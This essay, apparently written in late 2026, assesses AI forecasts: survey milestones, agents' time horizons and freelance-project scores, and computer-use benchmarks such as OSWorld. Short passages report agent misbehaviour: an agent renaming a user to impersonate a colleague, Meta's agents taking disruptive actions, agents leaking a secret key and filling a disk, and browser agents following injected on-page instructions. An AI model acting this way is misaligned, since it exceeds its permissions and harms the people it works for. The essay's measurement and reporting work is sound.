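Explaining a game program's moves may be the easiest task on the list to pass, because the explanation only has to feel "concise and complete to a layman". A language model can write a fluent account of almost any chess move, and many laymen would probably be satisfied. The wording does not require the account to be true, so a model could invent a sensible reason for a move that the program chose on quite different grounds. Passing honestly, by giving the program's actual grounds, may be harder than any other task on the list.

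The task as worded in 2016 is probably feasible, and roughly on time. In the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked a stricter version of the question: whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, meaning a correct explanation of its internal decision-making. About 61% of the 912 respondents thought this unlikely or very unlikely.

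The game task also covers "any computer game that can be played well by a machine". A model can draw on centuries of human commentary for chess, but on much less for a strategy game in which a program makes hundreds of small decisions a minute. There may be no short explanation of those decisions.

### Phone banking

The phone-banking task has the most obvious commercial value of these tasks, so lack of interest cannot explain why it remains open. An AI system has to provide the service as well as human operators do, without annoying customers more. It also has to handle one-off requests, such as ordering a replacement card or explaining part of the bank's website.

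In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts that it had linked to a new AI voice system, after staff reported that call volumes were rising. The reversal is evidence against the system the bank had installed, but weaker evidence about what a leading AI lab could have built in a year. It also happened more than a year ago, and models have improved a great deal since. A bank also has reason to hold back a capable system, since an error could send a customer's money to the wrong place.

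A trial would settle the question if it randomly assigned callers to a person or to the best available AI, then compared how many problems each solved and how annoyed the callers were. A system could answer every question correctly and still irritate people because it is slow or because they dislike talking to a machine. If that dislike remains whatever the machine does, the milestone could stay unmet long after the technical problem is solved.

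### Feasible but never shown

The surveys' definition of a feasible task requires only that a lab could succeed at it within a year, so a successful demonstration proves feasibility but the lack of one proves very little. This makes the forecasts much easier to confirm than to refute. Any tally of them will tend to contain too few late milestones, because overly optimistic forecasts about obscure tasks go unnoticed when nobody tests those tasks.

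Some of the tasks are obscure because the field has moved on. In 2016, researchers were interested in getting a neural network to learn sorting from examples and then sort much longer lists. The survey cites several research programs that had managed parts of this. A modern language model can write a correct sorting program in seconds and run it on a list of any length, and few labs now have a reason to care whether a network can do the sorting internally. A strict grader would still call the task undecided, because the respondents were thinking of a network that learns the procedure itself.

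The subtitles task requires a system to learn to translate speech in a new language using only films with subtitles, though it may have ordinary training data for other languages. A company adding a new language to a translation product would also use dictionaries, websites and recordings, so here too, a product that works well would not satisfy the condition.

One reason to presume that such tasks are feasible is that general ability has risen so much. Another is that labs can do more within the one-year limit as they become more productive. If AI now lets a leading lab do in one year what used to take two, tasks that were two years away are now feasible within the limit, even if no one has worked on them. With many agents writing code around the clock, a lab could probably build a StarCraft player that works from video, and perhaps an expert Angry Birds player, in well under a year.

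The counterargument is that the 2016 respondents also made assumptions about tasks that looked easy and that nobody had seriously attempted. They expected AI to do laundry sooner than write a school essay. A task's difficulty often becomes clear only when somebody tries it.

Short of a demonstration, the best evidence of whether AI can do a task is a serious recent attempt at something similar. The Angry Birds programs were real attempts, and they failed at least up to the due date. DeepMind stopped working on StarCraft when it had nearly met the milestone. Real attempts at phone banking have had mixed results, and work continues. Instead of the 20-minute Atari task and the Go task, researchers mostly pursued related goals that they found more useful. None of this shows that a lab would fail if it tried today.

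### Forecasts that moved later

The next survey offers another check, because researchers' median date for a task should have moved later if the task was proving harder than expected.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks in the 2016 survey with those in the later surveys and found that the expected dates had moved later for 15 tasks and earlier for three. The dates for surgeons, shop assistants and truck drivers also moved later, while the date for AI researchers moved earlier. Over the same period, the date for machines outperforming humans at every task hardly changed, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 survey. It is hard to explain why respondents became more pessimistic about particular tasks but not about all of them together.

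Part of the movement is an artefact, because respondents estimate how long a task will take from now, so the median date is always in the future. The 18 tasks appear to be those charted in the 2017 paper, and the original dates for four of them (Angry Birds, StarCraft, poker and laundry) had passed by October 2023. Those four dates could only move later, whether or not anyone had done the task.

AI Impacts kept every task from the 2016 survey, even those its own researchers thought AI had already done. In 2022 and 2023, it still asked respondents when AI would be able to win the World Series of Poker, three and four years after Pluribus, and when it would master all the Atari games, two and three years after Agent57. In October 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT, it also asked them to estimate when AI would be able to write a simple sorting program.

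Keeping the task list fixed lets the surveys measure changes of opinion on identical questions. But a respondent who believed a task was already feasible could only indicate this by giving a very short wait or a very high probability. Another respondent, who had missed the news or read the wording strictly, might answer ten years. Averaging the two answers gives a date in the near future that neither respondent believes. A later median is therefore weak evidence that a task is late, because the task may already have been done without every respondent knowing.

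Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys the trend reversed, with the dates for 21 of the 32 tasks moving earlier and 11 moving later. On average, the dates moved one year earlier. Since more than a year had passed between the surveys, the average remaining wait had shrunk by over two years. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the two surveys. All but six of the 39 tasks now had a median date within ten years. The six exceptions were installing the electrical wiring in a new house, working out the physical laws of a virtual world, replicating a machine-learning paper, researching and writing one, proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal, and solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Respondents expected the last task to take 27 years, the longest wait on the list, but AI did it in three years.

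## Agents that work alone on long tasks

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". He was nearly right about software, but agents had still not materially changed output in most other office work by December 2026.

### What people expected of 2025

Altman imagined managers assigning projects to an agent as they would to an employee. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, quotes similar forecasts from the same months. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, said that in 2025 ChatGPT would go from being very clever to doing things for people in the real world, such as filling in paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, predicted a "digital labor revolution" worth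 trillions of dollars. In November 2023, Bill Gates had predicted that agents would change how everyone uses computers within five years, so his forecast is not due until late 2028.

Other forecasts used METR's time horizons, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled that there had been fairly good arguments for expecting a horizon of eight hours by August 2025. The horizon that month was 2 hours 17 minutes, for OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, about six months late. This is a mild miss, because Greenblatt had described eight hours as what very fast progress would look like, not as his median forecast.

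*AI 2027* came closer with its prediction that coding agents would begin to work more like employees during 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo later graded this as fairly accurate, partly because Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year by September. The scenario also described agents in general as impressive in theory but unreliable in practice. Newport gives the example of ChatGPT agent, which spent 14 minutes trying to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

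Newport concludes that none of the promised change happened. That is fair for paperwork and booking hotel rooms, but too harsh for programming, where he accepts that agents had become impressive. His stronger point is that nobody produced an equivalent of Claude Code for other kinds of work. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, thought the industry had been too optimistic in its predictions and that "Decade of the Agent" would be a better name than the year of the agent.

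### How errors accumulate

An agent on a long job has many chances to go wrong. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the job, it will finish a job of ten steps about 90% of the time but a job of 100 steps only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A small improvement, to 99.5% per step, raises its chance of finishing 100 steps to about 61% and doubles the length of job it can finish half the time, from 69 steps to 138.

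The same reasoning works with time in place of steps. If the risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute of a task, the chance of success on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% time horizon and both t and h are measured in human working time. The horizon then works like a half-life, so the agent completes half of tasks as long as its horizon, a quarter of those twice as long, and an eighth of those three times as long. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this constant-failure-rate model in 2025 as a rough fit to METR's first results.

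Rearranged, the formula gives the longest task an agent can complete at a success rate p as h × log₂(1/p). In November 2026 METR put the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours. The table shows the task lengths the formula implies for higher success rates, and the wait between agents first completing a given task half the time and completing it more reliably. The waits assume that horizons keep doubling either every 3.6 months, METR's current estimate, or every seven months, its estimate in March 2025.

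| Success rate | Longest task, with a 27-hour horizon | Wait if horizons double every 3.6 months | Wait if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 6 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 10 months | 19 months |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 22 months | 43 months |

This partly explains the forecasts for 2025. A demonstration needs to work only once, so an agent that succeeds half the time will soon produce a good one. But a company that wants the agent to do the same task unsupervised may need it to succeed 99 times in 100. At the seven-month doubling pace that METR published two months after Altman's forecast, agents would take about three and a half years to get from the first success rate to the second.

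The formula treats every mistake as fatal, but agents can often recover. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and fix the fault. If it fixes nine mistakes in ten, a 1% error rate per step becomes a 0.1% rate of lasting errors, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. A constant recovery rate lengthens the horizon, and the formula still works. It stops working when the chance of recovery changes during the task. If an agent builds on a mistake it hasn't noticed, the damage may become harder to undo with every step. If it writes good tests early, later mistakes may be easier to fix.

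The formula also fails if some tasks are beyond the agent's ability. METR looked at how GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of the uncertainty about whether it would succeed therefore came from differences between tasks, rather than from chance variation between attempts at the same task.

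Running an unreliable agent several times and keeping the best result helps less if the agent tends to fail on the same tasks each time. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success on 87.5% of tasks. With GPT-5's pattern of results, they would do so on only about 62%, assuming a 50% chance per attempt on the third of tasks where its results were mixed. The user would still need a way to recognise the successful attempt.

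### How METR measures time horizons

METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do its tasks as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It measures each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, or uses experts' estimates where it has no reliable times. Each AI model attempts each task six times, and staff check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

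The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can keep working. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR chooses tasks that a person can do without knowing the background. It compares the people it hires to new employees or freelancers, who would take longer than somebody who already knew the project.

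METR's first paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of about 50 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached nearly five hours in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. By May, METR was warning that it had too few long tasks to reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The November tests added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Besides the 27-hour horizon, Kinniment and colleagues reported that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Models were weaker on tasks that are hard to score, though they were improving. Newsroom America describes one test in which models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

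Ajeya Cotra may have conceded too early that a forecast was too low. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already felt much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is only slightly above that median, though the comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks by then.

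Any exact time horizon is uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore better supported than the claim that agents can do 27 hours of work.

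### The formula against the measurements

GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The constant-failure-rate formula, applied to its 50% horizon, predicts 44 minutes. For Opus 4.6 the formula predicts almost four hours, but the longest 80% horizon of any model in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6 was released, was 1.5 hours. Agents are therefore less reliable on fairly short tasks than the formula implies.

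Part of the difference comes from measurement error. METR explained in March 2026 that errors in its estimates of task length tend to lower the 80% horizons and raise the most capable models' 50% horizons. One rough correction would cut those 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%. If a 30% cut applied to GPT-5, the formula would predict an 80% horizon of 31 minutes, fairly close to the measured 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, the same cut would still give a prediction of 2.7 hours, well above the measured 1.5 hours.

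The rest probably reflects differences between tasks. Including some short tasks that an agent can never do lowers its 80% horizon, and including some long tasks that it can do easily raises its success rate on long tasks. Both make success fall more gradually with length than the formula predicts. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. The 23 minutes in the table is therefore an unchecked calculation, and it is probably too high.

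### What happens inside the AI companies

OpenAI has measured how well its agents do work that its own researchers give them. The company had aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that month that the company had succeeded. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

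Two months later the company published success rates. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If a typical task took three hours, the formula gives a 50% horizon of about 2.7 hours, a tenth of METR's 27 hours, and a success rate below 2% on a task lasting two working days. The formula underestimates success rates on long tasks, but the September announcement is hard to reconcile with the November figure unless the announcement describes what agents can sometimes do, or tasks with unusually clear instructions.

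Performance also varied greatly between kinds of technical work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a finished model for users). Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agents' computing a day, so OpenAI was evidently not limiting the agents to save money.

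In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses these results and similar ones from Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's charts are badly misleading. His comparison implies an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and nine minutes for Google's. He compares these figures with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models' 80% horizon in September, based on their results on other benchmarks. That estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure.

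That ratio is too high to be a fair summary. METR's tests in November gave 27 hours at a 50% success rate, not at 80%. Naam reports a ratio of 33 for estimates for the same models, and at a 50% success rate the gap is only about tenfold. Some of the remaining gap exists because METR's times are for skilled people new to a project, while OpenAI's tasks came from researchers who knew their projects. A job that takes an insider three hours might take METR's contractors much longer.

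Still, a gap even close to this size is a problem for forecasts that extend METR's trend to ordinary work. The 80% horizon of 12 minutes is also much shorter than the 52 minutes that the formula predicts from a 50% horizon of 2.7 hours. One possible explanation is that some of the delegated tasks were impossible or lacked information the agent needed. If about 17% of tasks failed for such reasons, regardless of length, a constant failure rate on the rest would fit both of OpenAI's results. In that case, better agents alone could raise the success rate to 83% at most.

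### Tests on whole jobs

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built it with the data company Scale AI. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web design. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at over 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of more than 25 hours per project, and The Decoder puts the value of the work at $144,000. An agent does each project from start to finish. Human judges then compare its work with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

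The first results, in October 2025, were very low. *Beyond the Hype*, from the United Nations University, lists 2.5% for the best agent, Manus, 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7% for GPT-5. METR was already measuring time horizons of more than two hours by then. Opus 4.6 later reached about 4%. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1%, about twice the 8.3% of the next best, Opus 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

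The best score rose more than sixfold in nine months, doubling about every 3.3 months, slightly faster than METR's time horizons. Low scores multiply easily, as Todd found with FrontierMath, so the rise does not mean that agents will soon complete the remaining projects. But it is evidence that progress has not been limited to software. Stronger models have come out since July, so the best agents can probably complete more than one project in six by now.

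A strict standard for success explains some of the failures. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the standard as quality that a paying client would accept, but the work must also match a professional's to count as a success. A client might accept slightly worse work for a tenth of the price. Many of the projects also need drawings, 3D models or video, so an agent may fail because it is bad at visual work rather than because the job is long.

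TheAgentCompany, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released in December 2024, tests agents on office work that includes dealing with colleagues. It simulates a small software company with its own websites and a chat system, where language models play the colleagues. Agents get 175 tasks in programming, project management, finance, human resources and administration, with partial credit for intermediate steps. The best agent at launch completed 24% of the tasks, and one built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30% in 2025. When one agent could not find the colleague it needed in the chat system, it changed another user's name to that colleague's. Those models are now far behind the best, so the scores mainly record what agents could do in the year of Altman's forecast.

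More recently, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work and found that none met the standard it expects of its employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch's overall index of AI ability. The test was small and limited to one research organisation, but it used the best public models of November 2026, so outdated technology does not explain the result.

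### What messier work adds

METR's tasks have a clear goal, supply whatever the agent needs and can be scored by a computer. Most jobs lack at least one of these features. In its original study, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, it found that they did substantially worse when reviewers judged the whole result and not just whether it passed automatic tests. A team might refuse to use code that passes every test, perhaps because it is hard to maintain or ignores the project's conventions.

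An agent given an unclear goal may spend hours on the wrong thing. A client who asks for a "modern" kitchen knows what they mean only when they see it, so a human designer would show them an early sketch and ask. An agent working alone has to either guess or ask, and each question takes some of the client's time, which the agent was meant to save.

Missing context has a similar effect. An experienced employee knows which customer is touchy, why the last attempt failed and which figures nobody trusts, most of it unwritten. A new employee picks this up over several months, but an agent that starts each task afresh has to be told every time. Companies can reduce the problem by writing more down and giving agents access to old messages and documents, but somebody has to do that work first.

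The lack of an automatic check may matter most, because agents can't correct mistakes they don't notice. In software, a failed test alerts the agent to a mistake, often within seconds. An advertising video, a floor plan or a market analysis has no such test, so the agent carries on. This would leave it closer to the simple case in which any mistake ruins the job, and a 1% error rate per step ruins 63% of 100-step jobs. The difference in recovery could account for much of the gap between software and other work, even if agents made mistakes equally often in both. They probably do make more mistakes outside software, because reinforcement learning is also harder to apply without automatic checks.

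Even the Remote Labor Index understates these difficulties, because its projects come with a fixed brief and all the files. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed it and two similar benchmarks and concluded that progress on them should go along with real usefulness. But they argued that even high scores would not mean that AI could do digital professions from end to end, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

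### Altman's explanation and Meta's plan

In August 2026 Altman told the podcaster David Senra that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines" (TechSpot, *We've all been too ambitious*, 2026). He said he had underestimated the economy's inertia, because people keep buying from the same companies and want to keep using their tools the same way. He thought this was mostly good because it would make the change slower and smoother. He was talking about AI's effect on the economy in general, and did not mention his forecast about agents. In May he had said he was "delighted to be wrong" that AI would have eliminated far more office jobs by then (Small, *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a ‘Jobs Apocalypse’*, 2026).

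Altman shows the inertia he describes. In the same interview, he said that he avoids using Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, for his work and did not know what would change that. But inertia cannot explain why judges rejected five out of six of the best agent's freelance projects, or why six models fell short of Epoch AI's standard, because in those tests somebody had already decided to use the agent. Inertia better explains slow adoption in software, where the agents work well.

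Meta abandoned a plan to become "AI-native" that included cutting some teams by 60% and having agents take over much of the work, according to an Ars Technica report summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). During the effort, agents took what the report called "large-scale, disruptive actions". Meta gave up on replacing whole teams with agents but still reorganised around AI. It laid off about 8,000 people in May 2026, citing AI, and moved another 7,000 to AI projects, according to Moneywise.

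Meta had plenty of money, skilled engineers and a management that wanted the plan to work, so its retreat is better evidence than an ordinary company's caution. It is still a single case, and a plan to cut teams by more than half could fail because of bad management or angry staff even if the agents were excellent. The agents' disruptive actions do suggest that reliability was part of the trouble. Time horizons count an unfinished task and a large, unwanted change equally as failures, although the first wastes some of the employer's time and the second can outweigh everything the agent has ever saved.

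### The verdict in December 2026

In software, agents have joined the workforce. They were changing output at the leading AI companies by May 2026 at the latest, when Anthropic credited Claude with more than 80% of the code the company merged. Measured from the end of 2025, Altman's forecast was therefore at most five months late at those companies. The change is smaller in the wider software industry, where developers attributed about 30% of merged code to AI in early 2026. Agents still can't dependably complete long software tasks alone. The best public models complete tasks of about three working days half the time, and by the most favourable calculation they succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of 23 minutes.

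Outside software, the forecast remains unmet 11 months after its deadline. Agents do useful parts of many jobs, and by July 2026 the best could complete about one in six freelance projects to a professional standard. Scores are rising quickly enough that this assessment may change within a year.

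## Operating ordinary software through the screen

Most office work outside programming takes place in software built for people, such as spreadsheets, booking sites and expenses portals. An AI agent can operate many of these programs only through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does, which researchers call computer use. Forecasters predicted agents' scores on computer-use tests fairly well, and sometimes guessed too low. Companies that promised consumers an assistant to do their paperwork and shopping were much less accurate.

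### The loop and where it breaks

In the computer-use loop, the model first receives the user's instruction and a screenshot. It outputs an action, such as a click on the point 300 pixels across and 540 down, a key combination or some text to type. A simple program performs the action and sends the model a new screenshot. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or impossible, or reaches a step limit. Some systems also give the model an accessibility tree, the text list of on-screen buttons and fields that screen readers for blind people use. Others let the model write code as well as click.

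To click the Bold button, an agent has to work out its exact coordinates on the screen. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can identify the right button and still fail because it clicks slightly off target. Clicking accuracy has improved a lot. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests finding small items in screenshots of professional software, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 92.7% for the new model, against 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent can usually see a missed click in the next screenshot and try again, but trying again doesn't help if it has clicked "Send" by mistake.

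Pages can also change after the agent takes a screenshot, so a button may have moved by the time the agent clicks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, tests this with a booking page that has a moving pop-up. In other tasks, an email arrives halfway through and changes what the agent should do.

Unexpected windows confused the models of 2024. Logins are awkward however good the model is, because the user has to share a password or stay nearby to enter a code from a phone. Many sites also try to block automated visitors. *OSWorld 2.0* uses its own copies of 31 websites partly to avoid such blocks, so its scores don't measure how well models cope with them.

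On long tasks, agents forget a condition in the original request, guess when they should ask, or submit a form without checking it. The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* spent less than 7% of their effort correcting their own mistakes, which lets errors accumulate.

The most dangerous failure is following malicious instructions that appear on the screen. The model receives everything on the screen as input alongside the user's request, so a web page can include a sentence telling the agent to forward the user's emails to a stranger. When Anthropic tested a version of Claude inside the Chrome browser in August 2025, such attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special defences and 11.2% with them. Newer models are safer. On tasks that OpenAI chose because they provoke many kinds of misbehaviour, the failure rate fell from 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% for Astra. Even a low success rate for hostile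 text is worrying, because an attacker can put the same text in front of thousands of agents and needs only a few to follow it.

### Promises and forecasts

In September 2022 the start-up Adept showed a model that could work a web browser. Adept predicted that people would soon tell their computers what to do in plain language, and that today's interfaces would seem as dated as landline phones. In January 2024 the company Rabbit announced a $199 pocket device that would order food and book rides by operating apps for its owner. When it went on sale that spring, it could use only four services. Kevin Weil's forecast about paperwork and hotel rooms followed a year later.

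*AI 2027* was more cautious, expecting few people to use such assistants in mid-2025. Its examples of advertised tasks included ordering a burrito on DoorDash. In a footnote, it predicted that most people would at first be reluctant to let an agent buy things unsupervised, but that automatic small purchases would become normal over the next few years.

The scenario also predicted that the best score on OSWorld, the best-known test of computer use, would rise from 38% to 65% by mid-2025 and to 80% by early 2026. The AI Digest's readers were less optimistic, with a median forecast of 60% for the end of 2025. In June 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 72.3%, though from only 11 forecasters.

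### What OSWorld tests

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks for computers running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The tasks use a web browser, office programs, an email program, an image editor and other common software. An agent might have to delete Amazon's cookies or add page numbers to a document. About a quarter of the tasks need more than one program, and 30 are impossible, so the correct response is to say so. After each attempt, a script checks the result, for instance by examining the saved spreadsheet, but not the steps the agent took.

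Computer science students who had not used the programs before completed 72.36% of the tasks, taking a median of 112 seconds per task. The best model, which read the accessibility tree, completed 12.24%. No model completed more than 5.8% using screenshots alone. The students scored between 70% and 75% on every type of task, while the models did far better on typed commands than on office programs.

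The human baseline is fairly low, because someone who uses a spreadsheet every day would presumably beat a student who has never opened that program. *AI 2027* equates a skilled non-expert with a score of 70% in one footnote and 80% in another. The test has also changed since the students took it. XLANG Lab, the group behind OSWorld, repaired it in July 2025 after collecting about 300 reported faults, and called the new version OSWorld-Verified. If the repairs made the tasks fairer, people would probably score higher too.

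### When agents passed the human baseline

The best score was 24.5% at the end of 2024. In the summer of 2025, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* reported a best score of 45.2%, about 20 points below the scenario's forecast. That gap closed within months. The dates in this table come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results.

| Forecast | Predicted score | Due | First verified score at that level |
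|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey | 60% | End of 2025 | 60.8%, August 2025 |
| *AI 2027* | 65% | Mid-2025 | 69.9%, October 2025 |
| Metaculus | 72.3% | End of 2025 | 72.6%, December 2025 |
| *AI 2027* | 80% | Early 2026 | 80.4%, April 2026 |

The 72.6% was also the first listed score above the human baseline. The system that achieved it ran each task ten times and picked one of the results. With one attempt per task, it scored 66.0%. The first agent to beat the baseline with one attempt per task scored 74.5% in February 2026, but it could also write code, not just click. No agent working purely through the screen passed the baseline until 20 April, when one scored 80.4%.

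The 65% score that *AI 2027* predicted arrived a month or two late, or in December if only single attempts count. Repairs to the test may explain the delay. Operator, the OpenAI agent whose 38% was the scenario's starting point, scores only 31.3% on the repaired version. The gain from there to 60.8% in early August was 29.5 points, slightly more than the 27 that the scenario predicted. The AI Digest's readers were too pessimistic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* records a final score of 72.6% for 2025, a gain 1.35 times as large as those readers expected.

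By August 2026, an agent that could write code had the top score, 90.2%, and Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% using only the screen. Differences of a few points mean little. R&D World noted that Anthropic's figures had shifted after the company fixed a faulty zoom tool and let its models write longer outputs.

### Longer tasks and live websites

*OSWorld 2.0* came out in June 2026, when agents were close to solving the original OSWorld. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times longer than those in the original. One task is an expenses claim in which the agent has to follow a guide, find the right amounts in receipts and bank records, recover an employee's details from an old report, react to a new email and ask the user about an inconsistency.

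Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score is the average share of available credit an agent earns, and the strict score is the percentage of tasks on which it passes every checkpoint. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, had a partial score of 54.8% and a strict score of 20.6%. It cost about $72 per task attempted, or about $350 per task on which it passed every checkpoint.

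Task length explains only part of the drop. In one comparison, no model completed a task longer than 163 minutes, but even the best completed less than a quarter of the tasks under 45 minutes. The models operated the programs well enough. They failed mostly because they lost track of information that the instruction did not state or that changed during the task. Some agents also did harm while making progress. One published a secret access key along with the code it was asked to upload, and another filled the computer's disk.

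Scores then rose quickly. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* lists a partial score of 77.9% and a strict score of 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic had modified some tasks and the grading. Simular's agent had a partial score of 73.0% and a strict score of 28.25%. It cost $15.70 a task, or about $56 per completed task, a sixth of the cost for Opus 4.8.

In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a partial score of 89.3% for the new model on version 2.1 of the benchmark, using only the tasks that work offline. Part of the increase comes from the new benchmark version, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 79.5%, up from 72.6% on the offline tasks of version 2.0. Anthropic's comparison gives no strict score, but the partial score allows a rough estimate. When Fable 5.1 and Simular's agent failed a task, they missed about 38% of the credit on average. If the same is true of Fable 5.2, it completes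 about 72% of tasks. If it misses only 20% of the credit on failed tasks, it completes just under half.

In the same comparison, Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects to a professional standard, up from Fable 5's 16.1% in July.

Live websites have pop-ups, redesigns and blocks that controlled tests remove. Browser Use, which makes software for browser agents, has a benchmark of 100 tasks on real sites. Its *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports that Fable 5 completed 80% of them in June 2026, 12 points more than the next model. That is a good result, but the model still failed one task in five, and the run cost $580.87, or nearly $6 per task.

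### Average and consistent success

An average score cannot show whether an agent will succeed again on a task it has done before. Suppose an agent completes a task with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and pass@k is the average of this chance over all tasks. The chance that all k attempts succeed is pᵏ, and pass^k is its average over all tasks.

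An agent with an 80% chance of completing any given task will complete it eight times in a row only about 17% of the time, a measure called pass^8. An agent that always completes 80% of the tasks and never completes the others has the same average, but its pass^8 is 80%. The consistent agent is much more useful, because its owner can learn which tasks to give it. Most of the results that Yutori lists come from a single run, so they don't show which kind of agent was tested. Fable 5 scored 86.0%, so its rate of ten successes in a row could be anywhere from 22% to 86%.

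Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran agents repeatedly on OSWorld tasks. An agent built on GPT-5, released in August 2025, completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% all ten times. It failed every attempt on about 22% of tasks and had mixed results on the remaining 42%.

| Agent | Average success | Three successes in a row | The same, if all tasks were equally hard |
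|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5, in the Agent S3 framework | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% |

All three were much more consistent than the figures in the last column, so they resemble the agent that has learned some tasks and not others. Sonnet 4.6 lost nine points between its average and its three-in-a-row score, while the weaker Kimi lost 15. Models released since then are probably more consistent, but higher averages alone do not prove it.

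Random variation in the model's output is only a small part of the problem. Removing it made two small models more consistent and a third less so. Cosmetic changes to the desktop cut Sonnet 4.6's score for succeeding three times in a row from 61.2% to 55.7%. Clearer instructions raised it to 67.3%, and raised GPT-5's from 45.4% to 57.6%. The researchers wrote those instructions while consulting the scoring scripts, so some of the gain comes from correcting flaws in the test. But real users are vague too, and an agent that guesses what they mean may guess differently each time.

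*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that the steps an agent takes and the cost of running it should also be consistent. A company cannot easily audit an agent that does the same job differently every day, or budget for one whose cost keeps changing.

### Who uses these agents

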